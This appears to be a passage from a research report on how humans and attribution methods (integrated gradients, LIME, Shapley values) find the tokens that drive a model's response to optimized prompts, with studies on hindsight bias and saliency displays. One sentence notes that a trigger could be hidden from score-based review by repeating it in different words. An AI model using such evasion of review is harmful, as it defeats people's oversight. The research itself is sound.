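The supervised participants answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly and the online workers 2.66. Guessing would average 1.86. If participants knew some answers and guessed the rest, the supervised group knew only about 16% of the answers and the online workers about 13%. Yet a rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the different details.

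Because the final drop is partly a reasonable response to a bad score, the earlier stages are more informative for prompt review. Answering the questions didn't lower the average rating in either group, so people apparently couldn't tell how badly they were doing. Writing an explanation lowered the rating significantly only among the supervised participants, who spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 for the online workers. Making reviewers write out their reasons may reduce false confidence if they take the task seriously, but someone will still need to check their answers against the model.

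### Which remedies have worked

Courts have an interest in reducing hindsight bias because jurors in a negligence case must decide what a defendant should have foreseen, and they already know that the accident happened. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) presented nearly identical evidence about a drawbridge to 76 students. Some had to decide whether a city should hire a winter operator, who could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The others were told that the city had decided not to hire one, that a flood had damaged a bakery, and that the bakery's owner was suing.

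The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above

100,000 / 1,000,000 = 10%

Of the 25 students who had to decide before the flood, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 26 who knew about the flood, 15 (57.7%) held the city responsible for not hiring the operator. Some of this gap could come from the setting, because people are more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting.

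Another 25 students knew about the flood, but the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. Fourteen of them (56%) held the city responsible, so the warning seemed to make no difference. But the groups were so small that the result is compatible with a true reduction of more than 20 percentage points.

Other studies also suggest that hindsight bias is hard to reduce. Kamin and Rachlinski list unsuccessful attempts that included urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers and telling them about the bias. Guilbault and colleagues found that effects were no smaller in studies that included a remedy. Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes research in which judges who knew that harm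 had occurred thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

The more promising remedies for hindsight bias give people a specific task. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, participants in the successful studies had to write down reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts that supported each possible outcome. The students in their own study only had to imagine alternatives, and may not have done so. Even the successful methods generally reduced the bias without removing it, but *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997) reports one that brought judges' opinions of auditors back to about the level of judges who didn't know the outcome. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2023) also reports promising results from an instruction for jurors, despite the poor record of earlier instructions.

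Asking reviewers for too many alternative outputs could make the bias worse. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* links the size of the bias to how easily the known outcome and its alternatives come to mind. A reviewer who quickly thinks of two other things the model could have written may become less sure that the real output was inevitable, but one who has to list ten may struggle and conclude that nothing else was likely.

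Withholding the outcome should work better than any of these. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide about negligence before they learn what happened. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but that it would be very hard in practice, partly because jurors would probably guess that there had been an accident. Withholding the output is much easier with prompts. A reviewer can mark the tokens, then see the output and mark them again, although they will still know that a filter flagged the prompt.

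The reviewer has to record the first set of marks because memory is unreliable. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

### A test with three groups of reviewers

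Fischhoff's design needs few changes to work with prompts. It would start with a researcher using ablation to find the driving tokens in a set of optimized prompts, and then randomly dividing reviewers into three groups:

- One group sees only the prompt.
- One group sees the prompt and its true output.
- One group sees the prompt and a plausible false output, which the researcher presents as real.

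Every reviewer marks the same number of tokens in each prompt and rates their confidence in each mark. The researcher scores all three groups against the same ablation results. Nobody seems to have published a test like this.

Reviewers need a fixed number of marks, because a reviewer who marked every token would find all the driving ones. A fixed number also suits the problem because knowing an outcome mainly caused Fischhoff's students to shift importance from one fact to another. Before anyone marks the prompts, the researcher should decide what counts as a driving token, including whether deleting it must change the output's subject or only its wording. Prompts with backup tokens should be handled separately, because deleting one token at a time would miss them.

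The false output is the hardest part to get right. If it has nothing to do with the prompt, reviewers will recognize it as false, and if it is too close to the true output, the same tokens will seem to explain both. Choosing it by eye is risky, as the image studies showed with their foils. The researcher could write several candidates, ask a separate group of people how well each one fits the prompt, and use one that fits about as well as the true output.

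Pythia continued the prompt "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" with "to sell it to pay off her debts." A false output might be "to leave the city before anyone recognizes her." Reviewers who saw the true output would probably mark "painting" and "creditors", while those who saw the false one might prefer "escaped" and "Anne". Each group's choice would make sense to them, but at most one could match what ablation shows is driving the real output.

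### Scoring the marks

Suppose that a prompt has ten tokens, three of which are driving tokens, and that a reviewer marks three. Someone who marks at random will get an average of

3 × 3/10 = 0.9 hits

The probability of getting exactly k hits is

P(k) = C(3, k) × C(7, 3 − k) / C(10, 3)

There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three tokens from ten. Of these, 35 contain no driving tokens, 63 contain one, 21 contain two and 1 contains all three. A reviewer who guesses at random has a 22/120 chance, or about 18%, of marking at least two driving tokens, so two correct marks out of three are weak evidence that a reviewer can tell which tokens drive the model.

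More prompts make it easier to tell skill from luck. Over 20 prompts of this kind, a guesser would average 18 hits out of 60 and get 24 or more only about 4% of the time. A reviewer who gets 24 hits has probably done better than chance, but that isn't enough to make them useful.

They also have to beat a simple rule, such as marking the last token and picking two others at random. If the last token is always one of the three driving tokens, two of the other nine are driving tokens as well, and the rule averages

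1 + 2 × 2/9 ≈ 1.44 hits

The rule gets at least two hits 42% of the time and averages about 29 hits over 20 prompts. The reviewer with 24 hits would score above chance but below this rule. A rule that also favored nouns and other content words might do better. The researcher should choose the rule in advance and apply it to the same prompts.

Showing that a reviewer is slightly better than the rule takes more data. If the reviewer truly averages 0.3 more hits per prompt than the rule, and their scores vary about as much as a guesser's, the test needs roughly 70 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Averaging several reviewers' scores would reduce that number.

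### Reading the results

The table gives some possible results for prompts of this kind, where guessing averages 0.9 hits and the last-token rule averages 1.44. The numbers are invented to show the patterns.

| Hits with no output | Hits with the true output | Hits with a false output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Reviewers cannot find the driving tokens, even when they know the output |
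| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Reviewers do about as well as the last-token rule |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Reviewers can find driving tokens from the prompt alone |
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Reviewers match the prompt to the output, which helps only if the output is real |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Reviewers can find driving tokens from the prompt alone, but a false output misleads them |

The fourth pattern seems the most likely, because the reported outcome strongly affected which facts Fischhoff's students considered important. It would be fairly good for reviewers who always see the true output, since they would be using it as evidence and doing better than the rule. It would be worse for anyone who has to work from an unreliable log, or who reruns the prompt on a different model and gets a different output.

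Reviewers' confidence ratings can reveal a problem that their hit counts don't. Suppose reviewers average 2.0 hits with the true output and 1.0 with a false one, but are equally confident in both. The marks made with the true output are still better, and equal confidence is no reason to reject them. But a supervisor could not use confidence to decide which marks to trust, because reviewers would be just as sure when explaining something the model never wrote. If reviewers were less confident with the false output, they would be noticing that it didn't fit the prompt, and a low rating would be a useful reason to run the model again.

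The test can also show whether reviewers agree partly because they saw the same output. This is the case if two people who saw the same output agree more often than two who saw different outputs for the same prompt. The four annotators in the Pythia study all worked from the same true outputs, which could account for part of their agreement.

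## Attribution scores and their agreement with human judgments

A reviewer who knows what a model wrote may mark tokens because they seem to explain the output. A program computes attribution scores from the model itself, so hindsight can't affect them. But different methods of computing these scores often disagree about the same text. Researchers commonly compare the methods by checking which one best matches the words people mark, so the comparison still depends on human judgment.

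### Scores from gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change after a tiny change to an input. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and standard software can compute the gradient for every number at once by working backward through the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, discuss a common score that multiplies each gradient by the input number:

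gradient × input = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is one of the input numbers and f is the probability of the output. The product estimates how far f would fall if xᵢ became zero. The estimate is exact when f is linear in xᵢ, which is rarely true in language models.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which a gradient-based score is misleading. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output depends entirely on it. Something similar can happen when a model is almost certain of its output.

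Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole route from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input:

integrated gradient = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. For text, the baseline can be a list of zeros in place of each token.

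### Scores from deleting words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs. It works in three steps:

1. Delete random selections of words and run the model on each shortened text.
2. Give more weight to the texts that are closer to the original.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the output's probability from which words are present.

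The linear model is

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME chooses the w values that minimize the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))², and these are the words' scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper, warns that the random selections make LIME's scores uncertain, although Ribeiro and colleagues had thought the method fairly robust to this.

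Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a model's output among the parts of its input. Imagine adding a prompt's tokens one at a time and recording how much each one raises the probability of the output when it arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

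φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of tokens other than token i, and n is the total number of tokens. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the tokens in which exactly the tokens in S come before token i.

This helps with the backup tokens that defeated leave-one-out. With A, B or both present, the output had a probability of 0.9, and with neither it had a probability of 0.1. There are only two orders. If A arrives first, it raises the probability by 0.8, and if it arrives second, it adds nothing. So

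φ(A) = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4

and B gets 0.4 as well. Leave-one-out gave both tokens zero, whereas the Shapley values account for the full 0.8.

But Shapley values can't show that A and B are backups, because the values would be the same if the model needed both tokens. The probability would then be 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise, so whichever token was added second would raise it by 0.8, and each would again average 0.4.

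| | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| The model needs both tokens | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

A reviewer who wants to disable the prompt has to delete both tokens in the first case but only one in the second. The reviewer can tell the two cases apart by computing both kinds of score. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps, which color each word by its score, rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. The tokens in these cases don't, so a single score for each token omits how they interact.

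A token's Shapley value also shrinks as more tokens can produce the same effect on their own. If any one of ten tokens would be enough, each gets only 0.08, and a reviewer who ignores scores below 0.1 would miss all ten. Someone could therefore hide a trigger by repeating it in different words.

LIME's scores for the backup tokens depend on its weighting. If it weights all four combinations equally, A and B both score 0.4, but the linear model predicts a probability of 1.1 for the full prompt. If it gives almost no weight to the version without either token, both scores fall towards zero, as with leave-one-out. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes this kind of regression return Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP. It forces the linear model to match the original model's output on both the full prompt and the empty one.

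Even methods with similar guarantees can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

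### What the scores cost

The table shows roughly how many times each method runs the model.

| Method | Ten-token prompt | 100-token prompt | Needs access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 101 | No |
| Gradient × input | 1, plus a backward pass | 1, plus a backward pass | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass | Yes |
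| LIME | The user decides, often thousands | The user decides, often thousands | No |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | About 10³⁰ | No |
| Kernel SHAP | Up to 1,024 | Up to 2,248 | No |

The Kernel SHAP figures are based on the limit of 2n + 2,048 samples for n tokens in a widely used software library. A ten-token prompt has only 1,024 token subsets, so the program can try them all.

Attribution scores require even more model responses when a reviewer can see only a chatbot's text and not its probabilities. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that estimates each probability by asking for ten responses and counting how many meet a condition, such as containing the word "no". At the full number of samples, a 100-token prompt would take 22,480 responses. The tool therefore takes fewer samples when a user is waiting, and lets users group words so there are fewer parts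 to score.

### How researchers measure agreement with people

Human rationales are the words that annotators mark as justifying a label. In e-SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" is labeled "contradiction", and annotators marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Researchers compare words like these with the words an attribution method scores highest.

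To do this they have to decide how many top-scoring words to count, a number usually called k. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, show how much this choice matters. For two methods that each pick k words and have s of them in common, their measure of agreement works out as

agreement = k / (2k − s)

Two methods that pick four words each and share two get 4/6, or 0.67. If they share none, they get 0.5, so 0.5 on this measure means no agreement. Agreement also tends to rise with k, the number of words each method picks, because two methods that select nearly every word in a sentence must overlap.

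Kamp and colleagues applied six attribution methods to DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained on e-SNLI, and compared the results with marks from three annotators per sentence pair. With a fixed k, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both work by altering the input, agreed with the annotators more than the gradient-based methods did. Among the gradient-based methods, plain gradients also did well, while integrated gradients and gradient × input did worse.

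They then let k, the number of words counted, vary by sentence, selecting each word that scored above both its neighbors and the sentence's average. This picked an average of 4.5 words for SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while annotators marked about four. The methods that had done best lost their advantage, mainly because integrated gradients and gradient × input improved. So part of the apparent difference between methods had come from the number of words counted. But the improvement was largest relative to a very low fixed k. In the comparisons between methods, varying k gave only a small gain over a fixed k of four, and none over a fixed k above five.

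This way of choosing words might work badly on optimized prompts. It skips a high-scoring word next to an even higher-scoring one, which makes sense if the two belong to the same phrase. But neighboring tokens in an optimized prompt are usually unrelated, so the rule could skip a token that has its own effect on the model. The last token is often the most influential, but it has no neighbor on its right, so the rule could never select it unless the software adds a marker after it.

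An earlier study by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, reached a different conclusion using e-SNLI, movie reviews and tweets, with three types of network. Gradient-based methods agreed best with the annotators, but this depended on how the researchers combined the numbers for each token. For the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, gradient × input did best when they took the square root of the sum of the squares. When they took a plain average, agreement was about as low as for untrained networks, or lower. Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel out. Squaring avoids this, but it loses the information about whether a token made the output more or less likely.

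The two studies used different models and measured agreement differently. Atanasova and colleagues compared complete rankings of the words instead of the top k. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so coming first in one of these comparisons is not enough reason to choose a method for reviewing prompts.

### How well annotators agree with each other

If annotators mark different words, no single set of highlights can match them all. Researchers often measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

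α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for words that justify the sentiment of a movie review, 0.64 for words that make a sentence ungrammatical, and 0.46 for words that justify calling a post hateful or offensive. Annotators therefore disagreed 16% as much as expected by chance when choosing the sentiment words, and 54% as much when choosing the hateful or offensive ones.

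The sentiment figure probably makes people look more consistent than they are. According to the paper's appendix, it comes from two people who checked 195 sets of marks suggested by a language model. People who start from the same suggestions tend to agree more than people who start from nothing. The figure for ungrammatical sentences comes from the same procedure, with only 51 examples.

Mihaila took the hate speech figure from the original dataset, which had three annotators per post. For the same dataset, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report agreement of 0.42 on the label and 0.49 on the marked words. For Portuguese comments about politicians, which two experts annotated, they report 0.75 on the label and 0.62 on the words. So people can agree that a comment is offensive and still disagree about which words make it offensive.

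The chance-corrected agreement estimated earlier for the four annotators of Pythia's prompts was about 0.55, slightly above the hate speech figures. The comparison is rough because the estimate rests on about 50 tokens and uses a different formula. The annotators also had help from seeing the output. Without such help, readers should agree less about an optimized prompt than about a hateful post, because they can usually tell what the post says but may not share any interpretation of the prompt.

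Instructions can raise agreement too. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), another hate speech dataset with marked words, the researchers held extra guidance sessions and had annotators redo their work, after which agreement rose. Reviewers of optimized prompts could also reach a high alpha if they all learned to mark the last token and every noun, whether or not those tokens were driving the model.

People sometimes treat annotator agreement as a ceiling on how well an attribution method can do. This isn't quite true. Suppose that each annotator matches a shared consensus on a proportion q of the tokens and makes independent mistakes on the rest. Two annotators will then agree on

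q² + (1 − q)²

of the tokens. The four Pythia annotators agreed in about 80% of pairings, which gives a q of about 0.89. A program that reproduced their consensus perfectly would agree with each of them 89% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another. It would be an excellent imitation of the annotators, whether or not the consensus had anything to do with the model.

### Why agreement doesn't show that a score is right

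Annotators mark the words that they think justify a label. An attribution method gets a high agreement score if it highlights those words, even if the model relied on entirely different ones, and a low score if it correctly highlights something odd that the model relied on. Agreement therefore measures how plausible an attribution looks to people.

Odd features can drive a model's output on readable text too, as the full stop did on the jumbled prompt about Tom. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The words LIME identified as important in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation's implausibility was useful because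 it revealed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the data, but the same implausibility would have made the explanation fail a comparison with human rationales.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that human marks reflect what a model should do, while an explanation also has to work when the model is wrong. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge would act on that explanation.

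Measurements support the distinction between faithfulness to the model and agreement with people. Atanasova and colleagues tested faithfulness by hiding the highest-scoring words in steps of 10% and recording how far the model's performance fell. Most methods scored as most faithful on the simplest kind of network, a convolutional one, but agreement with people was always higher on the transformer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also reports a conflict between agreement with annotators and one measure of faithfulness, the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. The explanations that did best on most other tests showed this trade-off.

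Mihaila's method, ExpNet, is trained directly for agreement with people. It is a small network that uses the attention patterns of BERT, an older language model, to predict which words people mark. On hate speech, it had an F1 score of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of twelve standard methods. F1 combines how many of the marked words a method finds with how many of its choices are right. But ExpNet isn't trained to find words whose removal would change BERT's answer. Mihaila acknowledges that its results describe annotators' reasoning and not the ground truth.

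On ungrammatical sentences, none of the twelve standard methods beat random marking, which scored 0.387. Of the three tasks, this one is the closest to unreadable text. The methods may have failed to find what BERT relied on, or they may have found it but people noticed something else. Agreement scores can't show which explanation is right.

Mihaila nevertheless thinks plausibility is the better standard for high-stakes uses, because deletion tests have their own problems. Deleting words creates text unlike any the model was trained on, and the model may compensate for a missing word in other ways. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the first problem in *AttributionLab*, using image networks whose weights they had set by hand so that they knew which pixels mattered. When they made a network behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colors, tests that altered the image became unreliable.

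These are good reasons to be careful when using deletion to judge how a model reasons internally, but they matter less for reviewing prompts. A reviewer who wants to know whether a prompt still works without a certain token can find out directly by deleting the token and running the prompt.

### When agreement could still be useful

One reply is that agreement with human judgments should be good evidence wherever a model is known to reason much as people do. If a model judges movie reviews by words such as "excellent" and "terrible", a method that highlights those words is probably right. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for this when they suggest judging faithfulness separately for each task, model or kind of input.

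*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that plausibility and faithfulness tended to rise together in written explanations from several language models on two ordinary tasks. GPT-4o judged plausibility against human explanations, and the paper cautions that the sample was small. The correlation also seems to be between models, with larger and better-trained ones doing well on both, so it may not mean that a given model's more convincing explanations are more faithful.

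The reply works on optimized prompts only if people have a reasonably consistent idea of what matters in them and the model relies on the same things. Some evidence supports both conditions. The Pythia annotators agreed well beyond chance and tended to mark tokens with few equivalents. Models also seem to process these prompts much as they process normal text.

Feng and colleagues showed with their reduced questions that models can use text that makes no sense to people. In an optimized prompt, the most influential token is often a punctuation mark that few people would pick as the most influential. The assumption that a model reasons as people do is therefore weakest for the inputs that reviewers find hardest to read.

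The reply might still work if a team ran ablations on a sample of flagged prompts, checked how often human marks matched the results, and relied on those marks for similar prompts only if the match was good. But it is hard to decide which prompts are similar. Two strings can look equally garbled even though a model responds to a recognizable noun in one and the final punctuation in the other, and a different model may respond to neither. For a single prompt, running the ablation is simpler than arguing from human agreement.

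### Newer methods for generative models

Most of the methods above began with classifiers, which choose one label. Newer ones try to explain whole passages of generated text. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, start from the backup problem. For the request "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", they argue that leave-one-out would rank "his" highest, because the model can infer "doctor" from "patient" and the other way around. Their program looks for a group of k tokens whose joint removal lowers the probability of the output most:

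largest drop = P(output | prompt) − P(output | prompt without the k tokens)

It uses gradients to choose a starting group, then swaps tokens in and out and keeps the swaps that increase the drop. This resembles the search that produces optimized prompts. With k set to 2, it should find A and B together in the backup example, but a reviewer wouldn't know in advance that 2 was the right number. Chang and colleagues tested it on ordinary instructions, news and similar text.

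In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested attribution methods on a task where the cause of the model's answer is supposed to be known. They hid a made-up password in irrelevant text and asked Llama-2-7B for it. A good method should give nearly all of its score to the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. But the seven existing methods gave more than half of their score to irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts, and more than 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens. Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

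This is a serious warning for anyone who reviews long prompts, but the test assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence. The deletion experiments showed that punctuation can have a large effect on a model's output, so a high score on a comma could be a mistake in a readable document but correct in an optimized prompt.

Their own method, attention bias optimization, adjusts how strongly the model attends to each token and finds the adjustments that make the output more likely. It was 10% to 30% more accurate than the others on the password test. It requires access to the model's internals, and it measures the effect of giving a token more attention, which may differ from the effect of deleting it.

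Other recent methods score larger units than tokens. The tool by Boyle and colleagues relies on users to group words that belong together, as one did with "only dish" in a restaurant review. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) scores whole sentences. Its method trains a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to learn which sentences go together. The network can then score a new prompt without running the original model, which would suit a team with many prompts to check. But a ten-token optimized prompt may contain no sentences or natural groups, and a network trained on ordinary conversations is unlikely to link a garbled string with its output.

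None of these teams reports a test on optimized prompts, and nobody else seems to have published one as of December 2026. The test would take fairly little compute. Computing exact Shapley values for all 208 ten-token Pythia prompts would take 208 × 1,024, or about 213,000, model runs. The replacement test on the same prompts, with 10,000 candidates for each remaining token, took roughly 80 times as many. Researchers could then check whether each method's top-scoring tokens are the ones with the fewest equivalents, and whether the method finds those tokens more often than the four annotators did.

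## What reviewers gain from highlighted tokens and readable translations

Reviewers usually see attribution scores as colors, with darker shading on the words that matter more. They can misread the shading, or read it correctly and still make a worse decision than they would without it. Another option is to replace the unreadable prompt with a readable one that has the same effect.

### Reading importance from color

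Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people judge a highlighted word's importance by its color alone. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word in a shade of red that supposedly showed how much it had mattered to a model that judged whether the review was positive. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any pattern in the ratings beyond the effect of color had to come from the words, the layout or the workers.

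Color had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word gets a larger patch of red. Words in short sentences and words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, and ratings rose gradually as the experiment went on.

A follow-up by Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the color of the next word affects participants' ratings. Of its 100 participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model. The table compares the random-score experiments using the F statistic, which is larger when the evidence that a factor affects the ratings is stronger. F isn't measured in rating points, and rows can be compared only roughly.

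| Factor | 2022, review sentences | 2023, Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own color | 728.9 | 580.9 |
| Word length | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| How far into the experiment the sentence came | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| Color rank within the sentence | 4.4 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Color of an unrelated word on the left | Not tested | 1.5 |
| Color of a left neighbor in the same phrase | Not tested | 0.5 |
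| Color of an unrelated word on the right | Not tested | 0.5 |
| Color of a right neighbor in the same phrase | Not tested | 0.0 (not significant) |

People mostly read the colors as intended, with small distortions. The effects of neighboring words are among the smallest, but they matter for optimized prompts, where adjacent tokens are usually unrelated. With random scores, an unrelated neighbor had a contrast effect, so a word looked less important beside a darker one. A word to the left in the same phrase could have the opposite effect. The pattern was different with SHAP scores, so it is hard to predict which way a given display will mislead reviewers.

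Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections with 60 new participants, using scores from integrated gradients. In one, they darkened the color of words that people tend to underrate and lightened those they overrate. This removed the upward drift over the session but left a different distortion caused by word length. In the other, they drew a bar of the same width for each word, which removed the effect of word length. Most of the other distortions remained under both corrections.

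Some of the workers' comments suggest that they discounted highlighted tokens that seemed unimportant, which is a more serious problem than patch size. One worker gave a red full stop a 3 because it wasn't clear why a full stop would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color." In a German version of the experiment, 25 participants rated number words higher than punctuation marks of the same color. Punctuation is often the most influential part of an optimized prompt, so a reviewer who discounts it as implausible would miss the most useful information the display can show.

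The scores shown to that worker were random, and the full stop had no special importance. It is reasonable to doubt an odd highlight when there is no way to check it. A reviewer who can delete the full stop and run the prompt again can test whether it affects the output, rather than having to choose between the highlight and common sense.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether highlights improve decisions about images. They showed 320 people without special training a picture, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence. Participants had to say whether the label was correct. Some saw nothing else, and others also saw one of four displays:

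- a heatmap from GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which looks for a small region that keeps the classifier's confidence high
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier altogether
- the three most similar training images with the same label

One experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the other used pictures of 120 dog breeds. A third of the pictures in each were adversarial. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The adversarial figures are estimates from the published averages for all images and for natural images.

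| Display | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, adversarial | Dogs, natural | Dogs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 73.2 | about 71 | 58.3 | about 68 |
| GradCAM | 73.9 | about 70 | 58.5 | about 65 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.4 | about 75 | 55.7 | about 59 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.3 | about 72 | 58.9 | about 67 |
| Three training images | 76.6 | about 75 | 56.7 | about 58 |

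On ImageNet, the training images helped most. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so the one that contained no information about the classifier was about as useful as the two that did. According to the paper's summary, attribution maps hurt performance on dog images, but the effect was significant only for Extremal Perturbation. The training images hurt about as much as Extremal Perturbation did, and GradCAM made no clear difference.

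Every image in the adversarial columns had a wrong label, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. These columns therefore measure how suspicious people were. On natural dog pictures, people accepted 67% of the labels when they saw only the confidence, and 73% when they also saw Extremal Perturbation maps or training images. Most participants couldn't tell similar breeds apart, and a highlighted patch of fur or three pictures of a near-identical dog seem to have reassured them.

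Whether reassurance does harm depends on how often the model is right, and the experiment deliberately included many errors. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the natural ImageNet results to match how often each kind of image occurs, people with heatmaps scored as high as 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people shown only the model's confidence. The gain came largely from accepting correct labels. GradCAM raised acceptance of correct, confident labels from 92% to 98%. In the controlled set, people caught 59% of errors with GradCAM and 61% without it. A reviewer of flagged prompts is mainly there to catch errors, so the error-catching rate is the relevant result.

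In a small extra test, five researchers who knew GradCAM well still scored lower with its heatmaps (68.0%) than six who worked with training images (76.7%).

### Convincing support for wrong answers

The same problem appears with text. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people eight questions about short passages. Each question came with an answer that the researchers attributed to an AI, and half of the answers were wrong. Each group saw highlights from one of two attribution methods, highlights made by other people, a written explanation from a person or ChatGPT, one of several simpler displays, or no explanation. The explanations always supported the answer shown, even when it was wrong.

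Participants accepted 515 of the 544 correct answers (95%) and 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48%). For the questions with highlights, these were the results:

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| No explanation | 79% |
| Conservative LRP, another attribution method | 73% |
| Highlights made by people | 72% |
| The answer highlighted in the passage | 72% |

Participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, yet those with integrated gradients made the most correct decisions. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the less helpful-looking highlights made people read the passage more carefully. The differences in correct decisions weren't significant, and most groups had only 15 people, but the results suggest that users' preferences may be a poor guide to designing displays.

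People who trusted the AI more did worse, with a correlation of −0.38 between trust and performance. This is partly a result of the study's design, because distrust helps when half of the answers are wrong. The correlation would matter less for a model that is right 99% of the time, but it shows that a reviewer's satisfaction with a display is poor evidence that the display works.

The researchers also admit that when they looked at the machine highlights before the study, they liked those that marked the words they would have marked themselves and were disappointed by the rest. They call this explanation confirmation bias. A reviewer with the same bias would approve of a display that highlighted "Tom" in the story model's jumbled prompt and complain about one that highlighted the full stop, even though the second display would be more accurate.

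### Learning to predict the model

People use their knowledge of the subject to judge whether an answer is right, so judging answers is an indirect test of whether they understand the model. A more direct test is to have them study examples with explanations, then predict what the model will do with new inputs.

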